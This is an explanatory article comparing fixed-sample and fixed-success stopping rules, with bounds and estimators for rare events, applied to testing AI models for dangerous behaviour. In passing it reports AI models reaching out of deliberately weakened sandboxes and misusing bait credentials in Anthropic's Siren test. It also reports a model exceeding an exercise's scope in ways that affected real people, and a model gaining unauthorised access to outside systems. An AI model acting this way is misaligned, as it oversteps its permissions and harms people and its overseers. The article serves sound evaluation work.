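# Fixed-Sample and Fixed-Success Stopping Rules in Tests for Rare Dangerous AI Behaviour

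## What are the two stopping rules, and where do they appear in tests of AI models?

A stopping rule determines when an experimenter stops collecting data. The most familiar rule fixes the sample size in advance, as when a clinic decides to enrol 200 patients. Another fixes how many times the event of interest must occur and leaves the sample size to chance. Biologists and statisticians were discussing both rules by the 1940s. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) models now face the same choice, because some of the behaviours that worry them most, such as a model breaking out of the environment meant to contain it, may occur in only a small share of runs.

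A *trial* here means one run of the model in a test, which the evaluator scores yes or no for a particular dangerous behaviour. An *event* is a trial in which that behaviour appears. The *event rate*, p, is the probability that a trial is an event. Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they run the test to learn about it.

Statistics textbooks call the outcome being counted a "success", even when that outcome is a model stealing a password. Reliability engineers, who count breakdowns, call it a "failure". The word "event" avoids this confusion, though the fixed-success rule keeps the textbook term in its name.

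Under the *fixed-sample rule* the evaluator chooses a number n, runs n trials whatever happens, and counts the events. The number of trials is known from the start, and the number of events, K, is random. The probability of seeing exactly k events is

P(K = k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Each sequence with k events and n − k uneventful trials has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and the factor C(n, k) is the number of such sequences. The number of events in n trials follows what statisticians call the binomial distribution. Its average is np, so 1,000 trials at an event rate of 1 in 1,000 produce one event on average.

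Under the *fixed-success rule* the evaluator chooses a number of events, r, and keeps running trials until the r-th event appears. Now the number of events is known from the start and the number of trials, N, is random:

P(N = n) = C(n − 1, r − 1) · pʳ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ

The probability of any one sequence has the same form as before, but the counting factor is different. The last trial must be an event, since it ended the test, so the other r − 1 events can fall anywhere among the first n − 1 trials. The number of trials n follows the negative binomial distribution, and statisticians also call the procedure inverse sampling.

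The fixed-success rule takes r/p trials on average, but a single test can take far fewer or far more. If the event rate is 1 in 1,000 and the evaluator stops at the first event, the average is 1,000 trials. About one test in ten will end within 100 trials, though, and more than one in eight will need over 2,000. If the model never produces the behaviour, the test never ends.

Both formulas assume that trials are independent and that each has the same probability p of producing an event.

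### Haldane's blood cells

The case for fixing the number of events came from counting blood cells under a microscope. In *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling*, the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane (1945) pointed out that someone estimating how common a type of cell is in a sample cannot know how many cells to count without already knowing roughly how common that type is.

Haldane gave the example of counting 1,000 cells. If one type makes up a fifth of the total, its share is estimated at 20% with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 1.3 percentage points, which Haldane called "needlessly precise for many purposes". If a type makes up a hundredth, the estimate is 1% with a standard error of 0.31 points, nearly a third of the estimate itself. Haldane noted that this result would not differ significantly from an estimate of 2%. If two counts of 1,000 cells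 gave 1% and 2%, the gap between them would be about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96 for significance.

The standard error of an observed proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true proportion and n is the number of cells counted. If the investigator wants the standard error to be a tenth of p, then np, the expected number of cells of the relevant type, must equal 100(1 − p). For a type that makes up 20% of cells, that means 80 cells of that type, or about 400 cells in all. For a type at 1%, it means 99 cells of that type, or about 9,900 in all. The total is about 25 times larger for the rarer type, but the number of relevant cells rises only from 80 to 99, and it approaches 100 as the type gets rarer still. An investigator who wants a given *relative* precision can therefore decide in advance how many relevant cells to find, without knowing p, and count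 until they find that many.

A follow-up in *Nature* that April, *Inverse Statistical Variates* (1945), described the method as counting until "a fixed number of cells has been recorded" and held that, with modifications, it would suit other populations. Fisheries are one. The National Academies' *Data and Management Strategies for Recreational Fisheries with Annual Catch Limits* (2021) applies the method to rare species: managers wait until the fishery has landed a chosen number of the rare fish, then note the total catch. (The estimate that Haldane derived for this design is slightly different from the plain ratio of rare fish to all fish.)

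An evaluator testing an AI model for a rare behaviour faces the same problem as someone counting a rare type of cell, usually with a much smaller event rate, p. If p is 1 in 10,000, then by Haldane's arithmetic an estimate with a standard error of a tenth of p requires about 100 events, and so about a million trials.

### The rules in tests of AI models

Most published rates for AI models come from fixed batches. A current example is Siren, a sandbox escape test from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks inside deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish.

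*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that Siren has 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait is a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The instructions may add urgency or ask the model to search for something, but they never tell the model to leave the sandbox or authorise it to use anything outside. A second, hardened sandbox around the flawed one keeps the test away from real systems. This is a fixed-sample design because the set of scenarios determines the number of trials before any model runs.

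The event rate depends heavily on which behaviour counts as an event, so an evaluator has to decide this before estimating the rate. Anthropic distinguishes reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation, which it calls misaligned use. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and the Claude 5.5 models, 杨 reports that between 21% and 32% of scenarios involved reaching outside or trying to, and between 0.6% and 1.6% involved misaligned use. The rate of misaligned use for the earlier Claude Mythos 5 was 25.8%.

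Haldane's complaint about fixed counts applies to these numbers directly. If each scenario is one trial, 0.6% of 1,700 is about ten events, the same number as in Haldane's 1% of 1,000 cells, and the standard error is again nearly a third of the rate. The same company's tests also supply the needlessly precise case. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports a benchmark of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, of which Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%. On the same simple assumptions, the standard error there is about 0.7 percentage points, or less than a hundredth of the rate. The two batches are almost the same size. (Siren's scenarios differ from one another, so its rate is really an average over the set, and the binomial formula is only an approximation to how the count would vary.)

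An evaluator who probes a model until it does something alarming, then writes up the episode, is using the fixed-success rule with r = 1, even if nobody describes it that way. Often a reported count of runs is consistent with either rule. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. Those two numbers alone could come from a planned batch of 43 runs or from testing until the ninth such run, if that run came last.

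Sometimes the results change the sample size in a way that neither formula describes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through records of past tests for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth in transcripts that the scan had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

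Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one per 47,000, and four in 481 million is one per 120 million. Much of that gap is surely due to the kind of transcript, because Anthropic had picked the smaller pool believing that Claude could have reached the internet in those runs. But Anthropic scanned the larger pool only because of what its earlier scanning had found. Statisticians use the term *optional stopping* when an investigator decides whether to continue based on the results so far.

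The most common mixture of the two rules is probably the pass/fail test. For example, a company might release a model only if 1,000 trials produce no event. The model fails at the first event, so an evaluator who pays for computing time has little reason to continue. The test then follows a *truncated fixed-success rule* with r = 1, ending at the first event or at trial 1,000, whichever comes first.

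Medicine has long used the same method, called curtailed sampling. DeVeaux, Kane and Zelterman (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Using A Stopped Negative Binomial Distribution*, worked out its mathematics for a small drug trial of up to 17 patients. The drug passes if at least seven respond. The doctors can stop as soon as seven patients have responded, or once 11 have failed to respond, because at most six of the 17 can then respond. If the true response rate is 20%, the trial takes 14 patients on average.

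DeVeaux and colleagues also proved that stopping early in this way does not change the probability of each verdict. For the AI test, the probability of a pass is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ whether or not the evaluator stops at the first event. At an event rate of 1 in 1,000, the truncated test takes about 632 trials on average instead of 1,000, and at 1 in 100 it takes about 100. However, the evaluator does not learn how many more events the full batch would have contained.

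A report on a truncated test has to state which limit ended it, because very different results can have the same sample size. If the drug trial stopped after 11 patients, either seven had responded and four had not, or none had responded.

### Two teams with the same record

Suppose two teams test the same model for the same behaviour. Each runs 1,000 trials, and each sees its only event on the last one. Team A had planned to run 1,000 trials, which is the fixed-sample rule with n = 1,000. Team B had planned to stop at the first event, which is the fixed-success rule with r = 1. Their logs are identical, so the two tests differ only in the stopping rule.

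Suppose both teams want to know whether the event rate could be as high as 1 in 200. A *p-value* is the probability, if that were the true rate, of a result at least as reassuring as the one they got. For Team A, those results are one event or none in 1,000 trials. For Team B, a longer wait for the first event is more reassuring, so those results are a first event on trial 1,000 or later. Because the teams add up the probabilities of different sets of possible results, they get different p-values from the same log.

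The one-sided 95% upper *confidence bound* is the highest event rate for which the p-value is still at least 5%. Whatever the true rate is, a team that calculated its bound this way in many repeated tests would get a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of them. Because the two teams' p-values differ, their bounds differ too, at about 0.47% for Team A and about 0.30% for Team B.

The *likelihood function* is the probability of the observed data, viewed as a function of the unknown rate p. For Team A it is 1,000 · p · (1 − p)⁹⁹⁹, because the single event could have fallen on any of the 1,000 trials, while for Team B it is p · (1 − p)⁹⁹⁹, because the event could only have fallen on the last trial. Team A's likelihood is 1,000 times Team B's at every value of p, so the two curves have the same shape. Both peak at a rate of 1 in 1,000, and at a rate of 3 in 1,000 both are about 0.41 times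 their peak height.

A *prior* is a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about the event rate before seeing the data, and a *posterior* is the updated distribution after seeing the data. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, rescaled so that the total probability is one. The rescaling removes Team A's extra factor of 1,000, so if the two teams began with the same prior, they end with the same posterior.

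## How much does the stopping rule change the calculated bound on the event rate?

Team A and Team B calculated different upper bounds on the event rate, about 0.47% and about 0.30%, from identical logs. Each bound is the rate at which that team's p-value falls to 5%. *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial* (Scholz, 2007) shows how to calculate this rate for both stopping rules. Each calculation requires solving one equation, which a spreadsheet can do.

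### The two formulas

Under the fixed-sample rule, fewer events are more reassuring. An evaluator who has seen k events in n trials therefore adds up the probabilities of k events or fewer:

P(K ≤ k) = (1 − p)ⁿ + n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Unless every trial was an event, this sum falls steadily as p rises, so exactly one value of p makes it 5%. That value is the upper bound, and it equals the 95th percentile of the Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. If every trial was an event, the bound is 1.

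The beta distribution comes from treating each of the n trials as a random number between 0 and 1 that counts as an event if it falls below p. Seeing k events or fewer then means that the (k + 1)-th smallest number is above p. That number follows the distribution Beta(k + 1, n − k), and the bound is its 95th percentile, which in Excel is BETAINV(0.95, k + 1, n − k). For 12 events in 1,600 trials, an example from Scholz, the bound is 1.21%.

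Under the fixed-success rule, a longer test is more reassuring. If the r-th event came on trial n, the evaluator needs the probability that it would come on trial n or later. That happens exactly when the first n − 1 trials contain at most r − 1 events:

P(N ≥ n) = P(at most r − 1 events in n − 1 trials)

The right-hand side is the fixed-sample sum with one fewer event and one fewer trial. The upper bound is therefore the 95% point of Beta(r, n − r). An evaluator with only a fixed-sample calculator can get the fixed-success bound by leaving out the trial that ended the test.

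The lower bound is the same under both rules. It depends on the probability of a result at least as alarming as the one observed. Such a result is k or more events in n trials under the fixed-sample rule, and a k-th event on or before trial n under the fixed-success rule. These probabilities are equal because the k-th event occurs by trial n if and only if the first n trials contain at least k events. Both lower bounds are therefore the 5% point of Beta(k, n − k + 1), which is about 1 in 19,500 for both Team A and Team B.

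George and Elston, in *Confidence limits based on the first occurrence of an event*, reported the same pattern for medical databases. If a researcher estimates how common a condition is from its first appearance in the records, the lower limit matches the binomial one and the upper limit is smaller. So the stopping rule matters to someone who wants to show that a behaviour is rare, but not to someone who wants to show that it happens at or above a certain rate.

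### Which unseen results make the difference

Suppose a developer has to show that the event rate is below 1 in 250. Team A's p-value is the chance of at most one event in 1,000 trials if the rate is exactly 1 in 250. That chance is about 9.1% (about 1.8% for no events plus 7.3% for exactly one). Team B's p-value is the chance of no event in the first 999 trials at the same rate, which is about 1.8%. At the usual 5% level, only Team B can declare the rate to be below 1 in 250.

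The difference between the two p-values comes entirely from 999 possible records that neither team saw. Each has one event somewhere in the first 999 trials and none on trial 1,000. Team A's p-value includes these records because they are as reassuring as the actual result, which also has one event in 1,000 trials. Team B's p-value excludes them because its test stops at the first event. An event on trial 400 would have ended the test there, and that result would have been much less reassuring than a first event on trial 1,000. Each of the 999 records has a probability of about 0.0073%, which adds up to the difference of 7.3 percentage points.

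The same holds for any number of events. The rules differ only in how they treat records in which all k events came before the last trial. This is where results that nobody observed enter the calculation, and statisticians disagree about whether such results should affect the conclusions drawn from the data.

The fixed-sample bound for k events in n trials equals the bound that a fixed-success evaluator would report if event k + 1 came on trial n + 1. Team A does not know how long it would have waited for a second event, and its bound is as high as if that event had come on the next trial.

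Team A's bound is higher partly because a fixed-sample test of 100 trials has only 101 possible results. The lowest bound it can produce is 2.95%, when there are no events. Scholz simulated 1,000 such tests at each of several true rates. At a true rate of 2.9%, none of the bounds fell below the true rate, because they cannot be lower than 2.95%. At 3.0%, 3.8% of them did, and at 4.3%, only 0.9% did. The method is designed to give a bound below the true rate no more than 5% of the time, and for most true rates it does so less often than that.

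When events are rare, the possible results under the fixed-success rule are much more finely spaced, and the error rate stays close to the stated one. Dang and Krishnamoorthy (2021), in *Confidence intervals, prediction intervals and tolerance intervals for negative binomial distributions*, criticise the exact two-sided interval for this rule as too conservative, meaning wider than necessary, but their figures suggest that this is not much of a problem for rare events. With a target of ten events, the exact 95% interval contained the true value 99.1% of the time at an event rate of 90%, but 95.0% of the time at a rate of 5%. The approximate interval they prefer contained it 93.8% of the time at the lower rate.

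In *Improved interval estimation of negative binomial parameters*, Doi, Holladay and Schilling (2024) also shortened the standard interval while keeping the full 95% guarantee. They describe the standard interval as the natural counterpart of the Clopper–Pearson interval for fixed samples. For five events, the standard interval for the average length of the wait was more than 10% longer than theirs, and the difference was larger for one or two events. They shortened the interval by choosing its two ends together, so the improvement does not carry over to a one-sided upper bound, which has only one end to choose.

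### How fast the gap closes

When p is small and n is large, the bound depends almost entirely on the product np, the average number of events in n trials. Writing λ for this product, the number of events nearly follows the Poisson distribution, and the chance of k events or fewer is

e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λᵏ/k!)

The evaluator finds the λ that brings this sum to 5% and divides it by n. This λ is half the 95% point of a chi-square distribution with 2k + 2 *degrees of freedom* (the number that picks out one member of the chi-square family), so the evaluator can look it up in statistical tables. For the fixed-success rule, the sum stops one event earlier, so the evaluator uses 2k degrees of freedom.

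| Events seen (k) | Fixed-sample bound, times n | Fixed-success bound, times n | Excess of fixed-sample bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.74 | 3.00 | 58% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 4.74 | 33% |
| 3 | 7.75 | 6.30 | 23% |
| 5 | 10.51 | 9.15 | 15% |
| 10 | 16.96 | 15.71 | 8% |

With one event in 10,000 trials, for example, the bound is 4.74 per 10,000 under the fixed-sample rule and 3.00 under the fixed-success rule. Throughout the table, the fixed-success bound equals the fixed-sample bound for one fewer event. As the number of events increases, the difference between the two bounds slowly falls towards one event while the bounds themselves keep growing, so the percentage difference shrinks. It is below 1% at about 100 events, the number needed, by Haldane's calculation, for a standard error of a tenth of the estimated rate.

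The stopping rule matters little once there are a few dozen events, as a case from Scholz shows. Eight studs held the Space Shuttle's boosters to the launch platform, and sometimes a stud hung up instead of falling clear at lift-off. This happened to 25 of 912 studs in 114 launches, which gives a fixed-sample bound of 3.81%. If the engineers had planned to stop at the 25th hang-up and it had come on the last stud, the bound would have been 3.69%.

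The stopping rule also makes little difference for the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, which had nine events in 43 runs. The upper bound would be about 34% if the testers had planned a batch of 43 runs, and about 32% if they had tested until the ninth event. If there had been only one event in 43 runs, a reader would need to know which rule they followed.

One common shortcut adds 1.645 estimated standard errors to the observed proportion. The estimated standard error is the same under both stopping rules, so both teams get a bound of about 0.26%, which is lower than either exact bound. With no events, the shortcut gives an upper bound of zero, however few trials there were. Scholz points out that this makes its guaranteed coverage zero, because at a low enough event rate almost every test would end with no events and a bound below the truth. Dang and Krishnamoorthy found that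 the two-sided fixed-success version, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, often did so less than 80% of the time.

### Time-truncated and failure-truncated tests

Reliability engineers call the two rules time-truncated and failure-truncated testing. They run a set of machines for a planned number of hours, or until a planned number have failed. They measure running time instead of counting trials, and usually report the mean time between failures, θ, which is one divided by the failure rate. A lower limit on θ therefore gives an upper bound on the failure rate.

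The formulas in Fairbanks (1978), *Two Sided Confidence Intervals for an Exponential Parameter*, assume that a machine is equally likely to fail in any hour, however long it has been running. If T is the total running time of all the machines and χ²(d) is the 95% point of the chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, the lower limits on θ are

time-truncated, k failures: 2T / χ²(2k + 2)

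failure-truncated, r failures: 2T / χ²(2r)

The first formula comes from the Poisson sum above. The second follows from the gaps between failures. Each gap, doubled and divided by θ, has a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the sum of r independent gaps, scaled the same way, has 2r degrees of freedom. If a test lasts 1,000 hours and its only failure comes at the very end, the lower limit on θ is 211 hours if the engineers had fixed the time and 334 hours if they had fixed the number of failures. These limits are the reciprocals of the two teams' bounds.

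The stopping rule also matters in more complicated models. In *Reliability Growth Modeling Analysis of the Space Shuttle Main Engines*, Wheeler (1990) allowed the failure rate to change as engineers improved the engines, and still needed separate tables for time-terminated and failure-terminated tests.

Quanterion's *Confidence Bounds on the Mean Time Between Failure (MTBF) for a Time-Truncated Test* describes a long-standing disagreement among engineers over the degrees of freedom in the formula for time-truncated tests. Some authors use 2k, as if the last failure had ended the test, which gives no limit when there are no failures. US Department of Defense handbooks use 2k + 2 for the lower limit on θ. A proposal that goes back to the statistician David Cox in 1953 uses the midpoint, 2k + 1.

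The compromise can set the bound too low when there are few events. With no events, it gives an upper bound of 1.92/n on the event rate instead of 3.00/n. If the true rate were just above 1.92/n, a test would end with no events about 15% of the time, and the bound would be too low each time. A 95% bound should be too low at most 5% of the time. The 2k + 2 limit meets this standard under the constant-rate assumption, although Quanterion, a reliability software company, calls all of these methods approximations.

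Many tests combine the two rules. For example, an AI developer might stop at the third event or at 1,000 trials, whichever comes first. Fairbanks credits the statistician Benjamin Epstein with the solution for such tests. The engineer uses the time-truncated formula, with the number of failures so far, if the test reaches its time limit, and the failure-truncated formula if the last permitted failure ends the test. Epstein showed that choosing the formula this way still gives at least the stated confidence.

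If the AI developer finishes 1,000 trials with two events, the upper bound is about 0.63%. A third event on trial 1,000 would also give about 0.63%, so the bound does not jump where one formula takes over from the other. A third event on trial 500 would give about 1.26%. The developer has to choose both limits in advance, because the guarantee does not hold if either limit is changed after looking at the results.

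### When there are no events

At zero events the two rules agree. Suppose that one evaluator planned 2,000 trials and completed them without an event. Another planned to continue until the first event, and after 2,000 trials has not seen one. For the first, the probability of the result is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰, because every trial must be uneventful. For the second, the probability of still waiting after 2,000 trials is also (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. No other result of 2,000 trials is as reassuring, so neither evaluator has anything to add to that probability. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5% gives the same upper bound under both rules:

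1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, or nearly −3. For 2,000 trials the bound is about 0.15%.

The two rules give different bounds again once an event appears. If trial 2,001 is an event, an evaluator who planned to stop at the first event has exactly the same bound as after trial 2,000, because the fixed-success calculation leaves out the final trial. An evaluator who had planned 2,001 trials and saw the same results would have a bound of about 0.24%.

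Statisticians call 3/n the *rule of three*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in 1983 with *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients without a complication. How useful such a bound is once a model is in use depends on how closely the trials resemble that use.

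An evaluator can also use the rule to choose the number of trials. To get a bound of 1 in 1,000, Scholz advises running 3,000 trials and hoping for the best, "namely 0 events". But even a model that meets the target, with a true rate of 1 in 3,000, would produce at least one event in 3,000 trials about 63% of the time. To allow for one event and still get the same bound under the fixed-sample rule, an evaluator has to plan about 4,750 trials from the start.

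The approximation is harmless because it is always slightly higher than the exact bound. For 1,000 trials it gives 0.300%, and the exact figure is 0.299%. The difference is noticeable in very small tests. With ten trials, the approximation gives 30% and the exact bound is 26%. Browne (2022), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, suggested 3/(n + 1.7) instead, which stays within about 1% of the exact bound from three trials upwards. However, for more than three trials it is lower than the exact bound, which is less desirable in a safety test than being too high.

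Other formulas look like the rule of three but mean something else. Some people estimate the event rate after n uneventful trials as 1/(n + 1), as if the next trial would be an event. Scholz calculates that, as an upper bound, this would have only about 63% confidence. The upper end of a *two-sided* 95% interval is about 3.7/n, which is higher than the rule of three because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at that end. Lowering it to the one-sided bound for n trials takes 23% more trials, all of them uneventful.

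Two-sided intervals can contain the true rate less often than they should if the evaluator switches to 3/n when there are no events, even though the lower end is then zero anyway. Epstein proposed intervals of this kind for the combined scheme but could not prove that they worked. Fairbanks found that they fail over a narrow range of failure rates, even in a simple scheme that stops at the second failure, but proved that they hold if the engineer keeps the stricter two-sided limit at zero failures. Switching causes the same problem in a fixed-sample test. If the true rate produces three events on average, a 95% interval would miss it about 6.2% of the time, instead of at most 5%.

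The 3/n bound also applies to one behaviour at a time. Suppose that an evaluator watches for 20 dangerous behaviours at once and sees none of them in 1,000 trials. Each has its own bound of 0.3%, but the chance that at least one of 20 such bounds is wrong can be well above 5%. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, start from the standard correction, which for M behaviours and a permitted error of α is

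log(M/α) / n

For M = 1 and α = 0.05, this is the rule of three. For 20 behaviours it is about 6/n, so after 1,000 trials the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that every behaviour still unseen has a rate below 0.6%. The bound grows slowly with the length of the list, and 400 behaviours would raise it only to 9/n. M must be the number of behaviours listed before testing. Colombi and colleagues warn that counting only those that failed to appear would make the bound too low. They also prove that if the list has no limit, the number of trials alone cannot give a useful bound.

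## Which rule estimates a small rate better, and at what cost?

An upper bound on the event rate is enough to show that a behaviour is rare, but predicting how often a model will misbehave in a million conversations, or checking whether a new version misbehaves half as often as the old one, requires an estimate of the rate itself. For small rates, the natural measure of precision is the *relative standard error*, which is the standard error divided by the rate.

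### Known cost or known precision

Under the fixed-sample rule, the usual estimate is k/n, the share of trials that were events. Its relative standard error is

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

when p is small. Since np is the average number of events, this gives Haldane's figure of about 100 events for a relative standard error of 10%, and choosing n means guessing p.

Under the fixed-success rule, the number of trials N is the sum of r separate waits, one for each event. Each wait averages 1/p trials, with a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p. Adding up r independent waits multiplies the average by r but the standard deviation only by √r, so the standard deviation of N, divided by its average, is

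√((1 − p)/r) ≈ 1/√r

The relative error of the estimate r/N barely depends on p. However, the average number of trials is r/p, so a smaller p requires more trials on average.

Suppose an evaluator guesses a rate of 1 in 10,000 and wants a relative standard error of 10%. The table compares a fixed sample of one million trials with a test that stops at the 100th event.

| True event rate | Fixed sample: average events | Fixed sample: relative standard error | 100 events: average trials | 100 events: relative standard error |
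|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10% | 1 million | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 100% | 100 million | 10% |

If the guessed rate is right, the two tests give the same precision for the same average number of trials. If the true rate is 1 in 100, the fixed-sample test uses about 100 times as many trials as necessary. If it is 1 in a million, the fixed sample contains no events 37% of the time. The fixed-success test still reaches 10% precision, but it takes about 100 million trials. Even at one cent per trial, that costs a million dollars, which the evaluator could not have known at the start.

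Neither rule gets more information out of each trial. *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling* (Mendo, 2018) cites a 1959 result by Morris DeGroot that these are the only two *efficient* sampling plans for yes/no trials, meaning the only ones whose estimates can reach the smallest variance that theory allows. The fixed-sample rule reaches it when estimating the rate p, and the fixed-success rule reaches it when estimating the average wait for a success, 1/p. The choice between them depends mainly on whether the evaluator would rather be unsure of the precision or of the number of trials needed.

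### A fixed budget with no events in it

A fixed budget can fail even when the experimenter knows the rate exactly. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, studied how three small language models explain a rare breakdown in a tool they are using. Mao's software, not the models, caused the breakdowns at random, with a probability Mao had set.

Mao tested eight tool failure rates, from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10,000, each in 30 combinations of model and instructions, with at most 50 trials per combination. The prediction was that the models' explanations would get longer as failures became rarer, then collapse once failures were too rare to stand out. At the three lowest rates (1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000), the tool never failed in any of the 90 combinations, so the models had nothing to explain. This made an early analysis seem to show a sharp collapse, which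 Mao calls an *empty-tail artifact*.

The chance of no failures in 50 trials is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which is 95.1%, 97.5% and 99.5% at those three rates. From this, Mao calculates that between 28.5 and 29.9 of the 30 combinations at each rate should have had no failures. That treats the combinations as separate draws, but all those at a given rate shared one random seed, so they probably followed the same schedule of failures. If so, the chance that all 90 combinations had no failures was about 92%, because only three schedules had to be free of them. With 90 independent schedules, it would have been about 9%.

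Waiting for one failure in each empty combination would have taken about 390,000 trials on average, and the whole study had 10,350. Mao instead forced exactly one failure into each. When the models had to explain every failure at once, the sharp collapse disappeared, and their explanations averaged 17 to 19 words at the three lowest rates, down from a peak of 28 at a rate of 1 in 20. An evaluator studying a model's own misbehaviour can't force a set number of failures like this, but there are ways to make them more frequent.

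### One event in N trials

When a test stops at the first event, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the rate is, on average, far too high. The estimate is 1/N, where N is the number of trials run, so if a model first tries to escape its sandbox on trial 10,000, the estimated rate is one attempt per 10,000 trials.

The average of 1/N adds up each possible estimate times its probability:

p · (1 + (1 − p)/2 + (1 − p)²/3 + …) = p · ln(1/p)/(1 − p)

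This average is 4.7 times the true rate when the true rate is 1 in 100, 9.2 times when it is 1 in 10,000, and 13.8 times when it is 1 in a million. *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners* (2024) derives this ratio and shows that it grows without limit as the true rate falls toward zero.

The bias comes mostly from tests in which the first event happens early by chance. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, only 1% of tests end within 100 trials, but their estimates are all at least 100 times too high and contribute more than half of the average estimate. The median estimate is only about 1.4 times the true rate, though about 63% of tests give an estimate that is too high. The bias arises because the evaluator estimates the rate as 1/N. N averages exactly 1/p, but 1/N averages more than p.

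The bias matters most when someone combines several such tests. If ten teams each stop at the first event and a reviewer averages their estimates, the average is still biased, and adding more teams would not reduce the bias. The reviewer should instead add up the trials and treat them as one test with ten events.

Haldane found an estimate that is right on average under the fixed-success rule:

(r − 1)/(N − 1)

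Like the fixed-success bound, the estimate (r − 1)/(N − 1) leaves out the trial that ended the test, and this removes the bias. Its expected value is the sum, over all N, of the estimate times the probability of that N. The counting factor C(N − 1, r − 1) in that probability, times (r − 1)/(N − 1), equals C(N − 2, r − 2), so each term is p times the probability that the (r − 1)-th event comes on trial N − 1. Those probabilities add up to one, so the expected value is the true rate p.

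The formula needs at least two events. With r = 1 it gives zero, whether the event came on trial 5 or trial 5 million. The only formula that is right on average at r = 1 is useless, because it gives 100% if the first trial is an event and 0% otherwise.

A single event does give a reasonable estimate of the order of magnitude. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) shows that every estimate of log p from a fixed sample is biased. The obvious one, log(k/n), is infinitely so, because there is always some chance of no events, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Under the fixed-success rule, an unbiased estimate of the natural logarithm exists:

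−(1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(N − 1))

*Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) derives this formula for two or more events, but it also works for one. If the first event comes on trial 10,000, the sum is about 9.79, which corresponds to a rate of about 1 in 17,800. The standard error on this log scale is at most 1.28, which is a factor of 3.6 in either direction. With ten events, the factor is about 1.4.

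### How many events are enough?

The relative error of 1/√r is an approximation, but mathematicians have since proved exact limits that hold for every p. *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling* (Mendo, 2018) reviews them. A result from 1976 shows that the relative standard error of Haldane's estimate is always below 1/√(r − 2) when there are at least three events. An evaluator who stops at 102 events can therefore be sure that the relative standard error is below 10%, whatever p is.

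Stopping at a smaller target number of events gives a less precise estimate. In the National Academies' guidance for fisheries, the relative standard error is just under 50% with a target of six rare fish and 23.5% with a target of 20. The guidance also lists 141% for two fish, which is too low when the fish are very rare. With a target of two, the relative standard error grows without limit as the rate falls. It is about 290% at a rate of 1 in 10,000, because in a few tests both events come very early.

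With a relative standard error of 10%, about a third of estimates are more than 10% from the true rate. An evaluator who wants to be within 10% in 95% of tests needs about 384 events by the usual normal approximation. Chen (2019), in *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling*, proves a formula for the number of events that guarantees this accuracy at every true rate, and it gives 839. At a rate of 1 in a million, collecting 839 events takes about 839 million trials on average.

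For many safety decisions, an estimate within a factor of two of the true rate would be enough, and this takes far fewer trials. In *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008), Mendo and Hernando worked out the highest confidence that any estimate can guarantee for an interval of this kind when p is small. By their method, nine events are enough to estimate the rate to between half and double its true value with 95% confidence, and the best estimate is then about 8.3/N. With eight events, no estimate can quite reach 95%. At a rate of 1 in a million, nine events take about 9 million trials on average.

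These guarantees treat overestimates and underestimates alike, but an evaluator may not. Mendo gives the example of estimating a true rate of 1% as either 1.9% or 0.1%. Both estimates are off by 0.9 percentage points, but the first is 1.9 times the true rate and the second is a tenth of it. For a dangerous behaviour, the low estimate is surely the worse mistake. Mendo therefore measures error by the ratio of the larger number to the smaller, and shows that 75 events keep the average ratio below 1.1 for every p. The method can also penalise overestimates and underestimates differently. As the penalty for underestimates grows, the recommended estimate rises from (r − 1)/N towards r/N.

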